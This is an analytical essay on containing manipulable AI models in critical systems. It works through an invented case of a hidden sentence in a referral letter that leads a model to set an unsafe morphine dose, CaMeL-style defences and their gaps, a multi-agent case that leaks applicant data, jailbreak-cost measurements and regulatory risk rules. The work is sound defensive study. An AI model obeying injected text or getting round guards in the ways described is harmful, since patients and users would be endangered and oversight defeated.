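Nobody can rule out a hidden backdoor in a large model or stop every prompt injection. Designers of critical systems can instead assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output, and build the rest of the system to limit the damage. This works well only when conventional software can tell a dangerous action from a safe one.

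In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to read patients' referral letters and set the rate of a morphine pump. People who take opioids every day tolerate much higher doses than others, so the model has to work out whether each patient takes them daily. Conventional software in the pump refuses any rate above 10 mg an hour. One patient has never taken an opioid and should get 2 mg an hour, but a hidden sentence in her letter makes the model conclude that she takes them daily and choose 8 mg an hour. The pump accepts this rate because it is below the limit, even though it could stop her breathing.

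### A simple guard with a fallback

A guard is a small program that checks a model's actions against a safety rule while the system runs, and overrides the model if they break it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. An AI model flies the aircraft, and the guard works as follows:

1. A conventional navigation system calculates the aircraft's position without using the model.
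2. The guard compares the position with the boundary of the permitted airspace.
3. If the aircraft is leaving that airspace, the guard disconnects the model and a conventional guidance system takes over.

The guard has to act early enough for the fallback to work. If the aircraft flies at 20 metres a second and needs five seconds to turn, the guard must step in at least 100 metres before the boundary. Engineers can specify and test the guard and the fallback in the usual way, because neither contains a learned model. An attacker who fully controls the model could still crash the aircraft inside the permitted airspace, but couldn't fly it into a neighbouring airport.

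Nuclear plants have several such layers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that stops the reactor if the others fail. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance. The limitation system is still worth having because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

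A guard can fail when its information is wrong. In a self-driving car, engineers can easily write a rule to stay a metre away from pedestrians, but the guard needs the pedestrians' positions to apply it, and these often come from the same AI model that drives the car. If someone wears a jacket whose pattern hides them from that model, the guard will allow the car to drive straight at them.

Some cars have simple emergency braking that doesn't depend on the main perception system. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this useful but crude. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. A more sensitive braking system would cover more situations but would also brake unnecessarily more often.

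Designers can sometimes avoid the risk from a manipulated model by changing the system's task. An autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception to watch for other traffic on a shared road, but not on its own isolated track.

### Independent sensors

A second sensor can expose an attack on the first if it measures something different. A printed picture of a child may fool a camera, but a laser scanner will show that it is flat. The scanner is little help against a false speed limit sign, because real signs are also flat.

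The system also needs a sound way to combine data from its sensors. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next few seconds the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, so it never correctly predicted where she was heading. No attacker was involved, but one who could cause the same confusion could do similar harm without hiding a pedestrian from the sensors.

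For the patient on morphine, a breathing monitor would be a good independent sensor. A few lines of conventional code could stop the pump when her breathing slows, whatever the letter contained. The monitor can catch the wrong dose because it measures the drug's effect. But it reacts only once the drug has begun to harm her, and many wrong doses cause no early signs. A patient who gets too little of an antibiotic, for example, may seem fine for a day or two.

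### Several models and one altered scene

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a system with diverse components is generally more reliable than a single component, but call it simplistic to multiply the components' failure rates as if the failures were independent. Some scenes are hard for every model, and nobody can run enough tests to show that the failures are independent.

Two models fail together even more often when an attacker is involved. Suppose an altered road sign fools the first model on 80% of approaches and, when it does, also fools the second 60% of the time. Both models then fail on 48% of approaches. This result depends mainly on the 60%, which measures how well the attack transfers between models. Evidence on transfer is mixed. Stickers designed against research models mostly failed on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested, but in the public competition run by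 Zou and colleagues, text attacks that worked against one language model often worked against others. A hospital that asks a second language model to check the first one's reading of the letter gains some protection, but it can't calculate the chance that both fail by multiplying their separate error rates.

Repeated checks by one model have the same weakness. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A model examines 12 camera images, and the software confirms a sign only if the model finds one in enough of them. The safety target allows the learned component a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 per flight.

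Suppose the model overlooks a sign in one image out of ten, and the software needs six detections. If the errors were independent, the system would miss about one sign in 20,000, well within the target. But if someone has altered the sign so that the model fails on every image, the system will miss it every time. A modest target is acceptable in Pai's example because the alert backs up a pilot who is also looking out for the sign, and a pattern designed to fool a neural network will often not fool a person.

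### Inputs unlike the training data

A system can also hand over to its fallback when an out-of-distribution detector flags an input that looks unfamiliar. A simple detector records the model's typical internal signals on its training data and raises an alarm when a new input produces very different ones.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to explain what out-of-distribution detectors should find. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions a European car was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the model may not have learned it because few training images showed it. A developer may also train the model on daytime pictures and then deploy it at night. The correct label for each picture stays the same, but the mix of pictures changes, so the accuracy measured in tests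 no longer applies.

This matters for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, because every claim in it assumes certain operating conditions. Hodge and colleagues say that developers must monitor those assumptions throughout the system's life and decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. False alarms also have to be rare. A detector that wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 will raise 108 false alarms an hour on a camera that sends 30 frames a second.

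Detectors may catch crude attacks, such as an image full of strange noise. But an attacker who knows about the detector can look for an input that fools both the detector and the model, as attackers have done with other defences. An attacker who alters the referral letter doesn't need to do this, because a letter saying that a patient takes morphine every day looks like thousands of genuine ones.

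### CaMeL's separation of plans from outside text

The best-known design of this kind for language-model agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. One plans and can use tools but never reads outside text, and the other reads outside text but has no tools.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in Willison's own design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model correctly decides to look up the address and send the document, but a hidden instruction in the notes can make the reading model return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker.

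CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from. On the morphine ward it would work like this:

1. A member of staff asks the agent to start the patient's pump. The planning model sees only this request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. When the program needs information from the letter, the interpreter gives the letter to the reading model, which must answer in a fixed format.
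3. The interpreter labels the answer with its source and with who may see it. Anything calculated from the answer inherits the label.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies rules written by people. A rule looks at the labels and allows or refuses the action.

The program might look like this:

```
letter = read_letter(patient)
daily_user = ask_reading_model(
    "Does this patient take opioids every day?",
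    letter, answer_format=YesOrNo)
if daily_user:
    set_pump(8)
else:
    set_pump(2)
```

The planning model never reads the hidden sentence, so the sentence can't add a step that emails the patient's records to a stranger or sets the pump to 50. It can still change the answer from no to yes, and the pump then runs at 8 mg. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker chooses among the program's existing paths but can't create a new one.

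The hospital could stop even this attack by forbidding any pump setting that depends on outside text, since CaMeL treats an action inside an "if" as dependent on the condition. But the agent could then no longer use referral letters to set doses, which was its job. A nurse could approve each exception, though Willison warns that people who constantly have to approve actions start approving everything. If the hospital instead decides to trust letters from referring doctors, the attack works again.

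### CaMeL's results and its loss of usefulness

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on groups of cooperating agents, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. The improvement was largest for older models. With GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection comes from the structure of the system. The agent that writes the plan never reads the injection, so even a better-worded one can't rewrite the plan.

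CaMeL also made the agents less useful. It lowered their success rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. These tests used only the separation between planning and reading, without any rules on data. Such rules can reduce usefulness much further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching them on halved CaMeL's usefulness on a set of banking tasks.

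*Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports the least favourable result for CaMeL. In its tests, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but scored only 31.0% for usefulness. On three of the seven agents it completed no tasks, because the planning model couldn't turn them into a complete program in advance. Many ordinary jobs can't be fully planned in advance either. For example, someone asked to find out why a pump keeps stopping can't list every step before looking at the pump.

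The results vary so much that the performance loss from using CaMeL seems to depend mostly on the task. CaMeL is better suited to a hospital procedure with fixed steps than to open-ended work. The loss is smaller with stronger models, which suggests that it may keep shrinking.

### Gaps in the separation

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents give one another instructions. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for information about job applicants from a database in which an attacker had hidden an instruction. Both agents correctly treated the database text as data. But the coordinating agent then pasted a summary of it into a message asking a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

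Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data, and making the interpreter enforce the separation. With this fix, no attack in their benchmark succeeded. It lowered success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

The tracking inside one agent can also miss the influence of untrusted text when that text causes the program to leave a variable unchanged. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. Their example concerns a secret bank balance, but the same gap could affect the pump. Suppose the program starts with a dose of 8 mg and lowers it to 2 mg only if the reading model answers no. If the hidden sentence makes the answer yes, the program leaves the dose unchanged, so the dose keeps its trusted label even though the letter determined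 it. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used a proof-checking program to prove its tracking sound. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and was about as useful as CaMeL without its rules.

CaMeL's rules also apply to one action at a time, so they can't easily require a later action. For example, a hospital might want every change of dose to lead to a check on the patient. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that examines all possible paths through the program before any of it runs. If a path lacks a required action, the planning model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the program. This can establish that the plan includes the check, but not that a nurse carries it out properly.

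Such gaps lie in the software around the model, where most real-world failures of AI systems occur, according to RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*. This is relatively good news, because engineers can find and fix faults in that software with ordinary methods.

### Design patterns and privileges

CaMeL is one of several ways to build an agent around a model that attackers can fool. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for specific jobs. The last column applies each pattern to the hidden sentence in the referral letter.

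| Pattern | How it works | What the hidden sentence can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, since the model never reads the letter |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the dose in a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and the system combines the answers | Change the answer for that letter |
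| Dual model | The planning model handles outside text only through variables it can't read | Change the content of a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change a value or the path taken |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes text, such as the user's request, once the model no longer needs it | Change whatever the model took from the letter before the deletion |

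Only the pattern that keeps the letter away from the model fully stops the attack. The others are still valuable because they stop the sentence from causing unplanned actions, but they leave it some influence over the dose.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find similar limits in their own medical cases, including a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from the official leaflets. To prevent it from inventing advice, the designers can have the model select passages from the leaflets and show the user only those passages, word for word. A manipulated model can still leave out the passage that says who must not take the drug.

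David C recommends a simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a hospital can't operate its pumps, so a model that has read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. On the ward, the agent could still propose a dose after reading a letter from another clinic, but a member of staff would have to set the pump.

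The rule doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack, and an engineer can enforce it with ordinary access controls. It helps less when the supposed author of a text has real authority. If the referring doctor is allowed to prescribe morphine for the patient, a model that has read the doctor's letter may keep that privilege, and an attacker could then exploit it with a forged letter.

### Industrial plants and the range of permitted actions

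Official advice for industrial control is similar. In December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run factories, power grids and waterworks. The agencies tell operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to make sure the plant can keep running or stop safely if the AI fails. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. A chemical plant could therefore use a model to suggest a more efficient temperature, as long as a separate conventional system shuts the process down when the pressure gets too high.

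David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Operators should therefore log the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and investigate any calls that fail. On the ward, several refused requests for 50 mg would be a useful warning, but a single request for 8 mg would give no warning because the pump would accept it.

Conventional software can narrow the permitted dose range for each patient, which reduces what the attacker gains. Suppose the hospital's pharmacy records show no opioid prescriptions for this patient, and a short program therefore lowers her limit from 10 mg an hour to 3 mg. The hidden sentence can then raise her dose by at most 1 mg an hour. But the records may be incomplete, and a patient who takes opioids prescribed elsewhere would be in pain until a doctor raised the limit.

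## Measuring the manipulability that remains

Lowering the pump's limit to 3 mg an hour caps the harm that a hidden sentence can do to the patient on morphine, but the hospital still needs to know how likely such a sentence is to work. Testers can measure how often attacks succeed, or how much time, skill and money they need to find one that works. The success rate depends heavily on which attacks they try, and the effort needed depends on who they are and what they know.

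### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If a defence cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts for the same 63% chance, which may take a script only a few minutes.

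Real attempts are rarely independent. If they were, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7% for a single attempt on Gray Swan's older benchmark would imply 99% after 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in half of the scenarios and succeed 2% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts will succeed in 87% of the weak scenarios and in none of the strong ones. An attacker who can tell which scenarios are weak will concentrate on those. Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than they would be if attempts were independent.

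Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to detect an attack. Suppose the hospital's monitoring catches each failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the sender. The chance that an attacker succeeds before being blocked is p/(p + d(1 − p)), or about 9% when p is 1% and d is 10%. Using ten separate accounts raises that chance to 62%, and an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the model avoids the monitoring entirely.

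### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers try *n* attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That probability falls to 5% when *np* reaches about 3. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

| Success rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no success | Time at one trial a second |
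|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby associate these three rates with weak, modest and strong assurance. If one attack succeeds during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers need over 50% more trials to establish the same limit.

Running three billion trials is more practical for a language model than flying three billion hours is for an aircraft. If a developer ran 1,000 copies of the model in parallel, each completing one trial per second, the trials would take about 35 days. At one cent a trial, they would cost $30 million, which the largest AI companies could afford.

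The result would still be hard to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby note that even a target of one in 1,000 is demanding, partly because the outcome of each trial has to be judged correctly. Testers of language models often leave that judgement to another language model. If that model recognises only half of the successful attacks, a test of *n* trials that finds none bounds the true rate at 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. The need for a random sample is a bigger difficulty. Engineers can sample weather conditions from past records, but they have no comparable source for future attacks.

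### Attackers who don't sample at random

A statistical bound can be rigorous and still cover only one kind of attack. *PROSAC* (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a bound for image classifiers. The tester chooses an attack, a limit on how much it may change each image, and two numbers, α and ζ. The risk is the share of all images the model might be given, not just those in the test, that it classifies correctly until the attack alters them. If the risk is above α, the procedure will declare the model safe with a probability of at most ζ. With α at 10% and ζ at 5%, a model whose risk exceeds 10% will pass at most one time in 20.

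The guarantee holds for all the attack settings the tester considered, such as the size of each step, so it is better than a test with one fixed setting. But it doesn't cover a different attack or a larger change, and an attacker can use either.

Random attempts can give a misleading estimate of how easily a model can be manipulated. A random guess at a lock's 12-digit code has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, so three billion guesses would very likely all fail. But if the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, a thief can find the code one digit at a time in at most 120 tries. Models can give similar clues, for example when a refusal becomes less firm or a detector's score drops. The automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues used on 12 published defences depended on such feedback.

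Results from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, show how much the choice of attacks matters. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it tested four leading models with 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations drawn from more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. The harmful requests concerned weapons and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one subject area.

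| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 1.8% with random combinations of techniques and 46% with expert guidance. Both figures came from the same model and the same underlying techniques, so a tester could have published either one. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no successes in 1,500 trials would mean a success rate of at most about 0.2%, but only for attacks assembled in the same way. FAR.AI deliberately left out resource-intensive attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and it warns that finding no successful attacks in this test doesn't certify a model as secure.

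### Expert hours to a jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, often gets early access to them and employs its own attackers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The time it needed to find each jailbreak is therefore more informative than whether it found one.

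The report compares tests of two unnamed leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Both tests concerned biological weapons. On the first system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the second, experts needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. That is roughly 40 times the effort, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

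The improvement doesn't extend to all models or all subjects. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, the team might need anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours to break the latest models, depending on the company. On less heavily defended subjects, the same model may take only about ten minutes. Models whose weights anyone can download are particularly hard to protect, because users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate filters. AISI broke them much faster than well-defended closed models, and about as fast as poorly defended ones.

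More recently, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, described how AISI's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biological weapons, since the subject was different, but it gives no sign that the time has risen much further. In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, the cost of computing or the number of queries would be a better measure than expert hours.

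AISI's testers sometimes have help that an outsider lacks. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switch off particular defences. An outsider would probably take longer to find the same attack.

However, the seven hours that one team needed for its attack doesn't establish a minimum, since the team may have missed a quicker one. FAR.AI's $14,200 isn't a minimum for all attackers either, because it shows only that one search method had found nothing at that cost.

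Neither measure means much without the other. A success rate of 2% may come from stored attacks or from a month of expert work, and an attacker who succeeded in seven hours may have been lucky. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend that test reports state the attacker's capability together with the success rate or the conditions for repeating the attack. A curve showing the chance of success against the attacker's budget would be better still. Developers who publish results for one, ten and 100 attempts have made a start on this. There is no common scale for jailbreaks yet, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company is working on one with industry partners.

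The published hours are also less useful to hospitals and car makers because they measure how long it takes to extract forbidden knowledge. There seem to be no comparable figures for making a model recommend the wrong dose. Seven hours is probably too optimistic an estimate for a hospital, because safeguards against biological weapons are among the strongest that developers build.

### Grading attackers by their means

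Security engineers had scales for attacker effort long before language models existed. Evaluators using the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, score the "attack potential" that an attack requires by adding up points for five factors. The last column below gives a rough score for the seven-hour jailbreak, assuming the experts used only public information and ordinary computers.

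| Factor | Fewest points | Most points | Seven-hour jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0, up to a day | 19, over six months | 0 |
| Expertise | 0, layman | 8, experts in several fields | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0, public | 11, known to very few people | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0, unlimited | 10, difficult | 0 |
| Equipment | 0, standard | 9, several custom-built kinds | 0 |

An attack that scores 9 or less requires only "basic" attack potential, and a product that can be broken by one doesn't earn even the lowest grade of resistance. To earn the highest grade, a product must withstand every attack the evaluators can find that scores below 25. The jailbreak scores 6. If the experts needed the kind of confidential information that OpenAI gave AISI, it would score 7 points more, or 13, which is enough for the lowest grade. The 40-fold increase from ten minutes to seven hours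 doesn't change the time score, since both are under a day.

IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems, has four security levels. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of control systems. Level 4 protects against attackers with the same means and knowledge, but with extensive resources and strong motivation. A plant operator divides the plant into zones and sets a target level for each.

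The standard then lists the controls for each level. For example, level 1 requires users to log in, and level 2 requires each user to have a separate identity. Level 3 adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for logins from untrusted networks, and level 4 requires it on every network. Engineers can check for these controls without attacking the system, and decades of experience suggest that such controls make intrusion harder. Nobody has an equivalent list for a language model. A plant can protect the computer that runs the model to level 4, but no known set of controls would keep a level 4 attacker from misleading the model through a document it reads.

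RAND, a US research organisation, published a similar scale for AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, and a company reaches that level if it can probably stop those attackers from stealing a model's parameters.

| Level | Attacker | Resources, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
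| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Theft of a model's parameters is a different problem from manipulation, but it makes manipulation easier. The thief can calculate gradients and practise attacks as often as necessary, and the developer sees none of the failed attempts.

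### Copied attacks and automated search

All these scales assume that effort limits how many attackers can succeed. That assumption holds well for a smart card if breaking it means opening the chip in a laboratory, because the attacker has to repeat much of the work for every card. Evaluators of smart cards therefore score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it.

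For a jailbreak, the second score, for using the attack, is close to zero because anyone can paste the text. Suppose an attack costs C to find and c for each use. An attacker who uses it on N targets spends C/N + c per target. If finding a sticker that fools a car's model costs $1 million, and the same sticker works on 100,000 cars, the attack costs $10 per car plus printing. A laboratory attack on 100,000 smart cards, with the same search cost and $5,000 of work on each card, would cost $5,010 per card. A single total score for finding and using the attack hides this difference.

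Copying also removes the need for skill. An expert may need seven hours to find a jailbreak that a layman can then copy from the internet in a minute. NIST quotes Vassilev's warning that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, somebody usually exploits the same weakness elsewhere soon after. The developer of a hosted model can block a published jailbreak for every user at once, but cannot change downloaded copies. A medical device may need weeks of testing before its maker can release an update.

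AI systems can now do much of the searching as well. AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July 2026, failed every time.

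This attack targeted conventional computers, not a model. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the network had no human defenders and that AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards against helping hackers, which an ordinary customer would first have to get past. Even so, the test shows that a score for attack potential can quickly go out of date. The network's security did not change, but a task that might have earned points for expertise and weeks of work in the summer took less than a day and $168 by December. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew a similar conclusion about conventional systems, advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget.

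The scales could still be useful with some changes. Evaluators could score an attack's discovery and its reuse separately, assume that the attacker has the best AI tools available, and give each score an expiry date.

### Making attacks too expensive

NIST reports that Vassilev aims to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can spend. He describes this as an economic equilibrium, which defenders have to keep working to maintain.

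Defenders can achieve something like this against criminals without exhausting anyone's funds, because an attack only has to cost more than it earns. But the published costs are still low. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert time cost $1,400, which is within reach of RAND's level 2 attacker. FAR.AI's $14,200 is slightly beyond that attacker's budget, but a criminal syndicate could easily afford it. The true cost of breaking the two best models may be far higher, since the search stopped without a success.

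Developers are spending much more than this on defence. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured in A100 graphics chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would cost about $1 million at $1.50 an hour. The search found some, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against them.

A state agency could match this. RAND's level 4 attacker could pay for about ten such searches, and the level 5 attacker for nearly 1,000. The defender has some advantages, such as having full access to the model and being able to block accounts that probe it. These advantages shrink if the attacker steals the parameters or can buy a car and extract the model from it. A state may also not be seeking a profit. If it wants to shut down hospitals during a war, it may spend far more on an attack than any criminal would earn from it.

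Vassilev says that finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a state. If AI developers made their models equally hard to attack, they would keep out most criminals but remain exposed to states. Making attacks harder is therefore a reasonable goal for a model that sorts a hospital's appointments, but it isn't enough for one that controls part of a power grid.

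Vassilev also recommends limiting the damage an attack can do, which defenders can do without outspending attackers. The pump's limit of 3 mg an hour holds however much an attacker spends on misleading the model. To exceed it, the attacker would have to break into the conventional software that enforces it, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that this is getting cheaper too.

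## Deciding how much manipulability is acceptable

The hospital in the morphine example can now estimate how often a hidden sentence fools its model and roughly what such an attack costs. It still has to decide whether to let the model set the pump. No major regulator seems to have published a limit on how easily attackers may fool an AI model in a critical system. But regulators have decided how much risk to accept in other areas for decades, mostly by using one of three rules.

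### Three rules for accepting risk

British employers must make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They have to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. This test goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. The British safety regulator also treats some risks as unacceptable no matter how much it would cost to reduce them. For members of the public, it sets that limit at about a one in 10,000 chance of death per year.

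ALARP is easy to apply to measures that cost little. The short program that lowers the patient's limit from 10 mg an hour to 3 mg is inexpensive and removes most of the danger, so a hospital that left it out would break the rule. ALARP is less helpful with the weakness in the model itself, because the value of a defence depends on how many attacks it will stop, which is very hard to forecast. Also, if no complete fix exists, a developer can claim to have done everything practicable while the model is still easy to fool. Teichmann (2026) accepts in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the maker of an AI system for balancing a power grid might argue this way about a rare fault that nobody can yet fix. The argument is weaker for prompt injection, because a hospital can also reduce that risk by not letting the model control the pump.

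French railway engineers require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. This test is hard to apply to AI models because people can be fooled too. A doctor who reads a forged letter saying that the patient takes morphine every day may well prescribe 8 mg an hour. White text on a white page fools only the model, though, and an attacker could send the same text to every hospital that uses the model. A fair comparison would need to consider each kind of attack and how easily it spreads. It would also need to allow for the new system's lack of a track record, since attackers may ignore it until it is widely used.

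Aviation sets a numerical limit on how often a failure may happen, depending on how bad it would be. Pai applies such a limit to a neural network in a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs. Losing the warning is a "minor" failure, so the rules allow it once in 1,000 flight hours. The safety analysis allows a missed sign in 4 of 10,000 flights, which Pai halves to 2 in 10,000 signs because an average flight passes two. Applying such a limit to a neural network would be new for aviation, which sets these figures for hardware but deliberately not for software. Software developers instead follow procedures that are stricter when the possible consequences are worse.

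A trained model that has stopped learning gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. Pai therefore defines its failure probability by how often the inputs it gets wrong turn up:

P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of [1 if the model gets x wrong, otherwise 0] × P(x)

An attacker who can't modify the model can still change P(x), the probability that input x occurs, by repeatedly presenting an input the model gets wrong. A numerical ceiling therefore needs an assumption about who chooses the inputs.

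### "Judged to be acceptable"

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't clearly choose any of these rules. Its high-risk category includes AI in the safety components of medical devices and machinery, and in critical infrastructure. The Act's risk-management article, *Article 9* (European Commission, as amended to July 2026), requires that the risk remaining from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must first reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". They must then control the risks they can't eliminate, inform users and, where appropriate, train them.

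Providers must also test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but Article 9 doesn't set the thresholds or name anyone to judge them, so providers have to choose their own. Levy and Perl cite legal research finding that providers largely certify themselves.

Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Teichmann considers it foreseeable that malicious actors will try to manipulate AI in critical infrastructure. However, Article 9 applies only to risks that providers can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design or technical information. Prompt injection is probably covered even if nobody can eliminate it, because a provider can reduce the risk by restricting the model's tools. Article 15 separately requires resistance to attacks.

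Lawyers disagree about how strict the test is. The Commission's first draft would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable and argued for a test of what is reasonable. The final text drops the phrase, but lawmakers also rejected a proposal to add reasonableness to the test of acceptability. Teichmann reads the result as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), while other lawyers read it as an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

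What a supplier has to install can depend on which reading applies. Suppose a defence costs €150,000 a year and would prevent harm valued at €100,000 a year. A supplier who only compares costs and benefits can leave it out. Under ALARP the supplier would probably have to install it, because the cost is not grossly higher than the benefit. If the defence cost €5 million a year, ALARP wouldn't require it either, but a strict reading of "as far as possible" would.

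Another dispute is whether a very useful system may carry more risk. EU law on medical devices expressly weighs risks against benefits to the patient, while Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention benefits.

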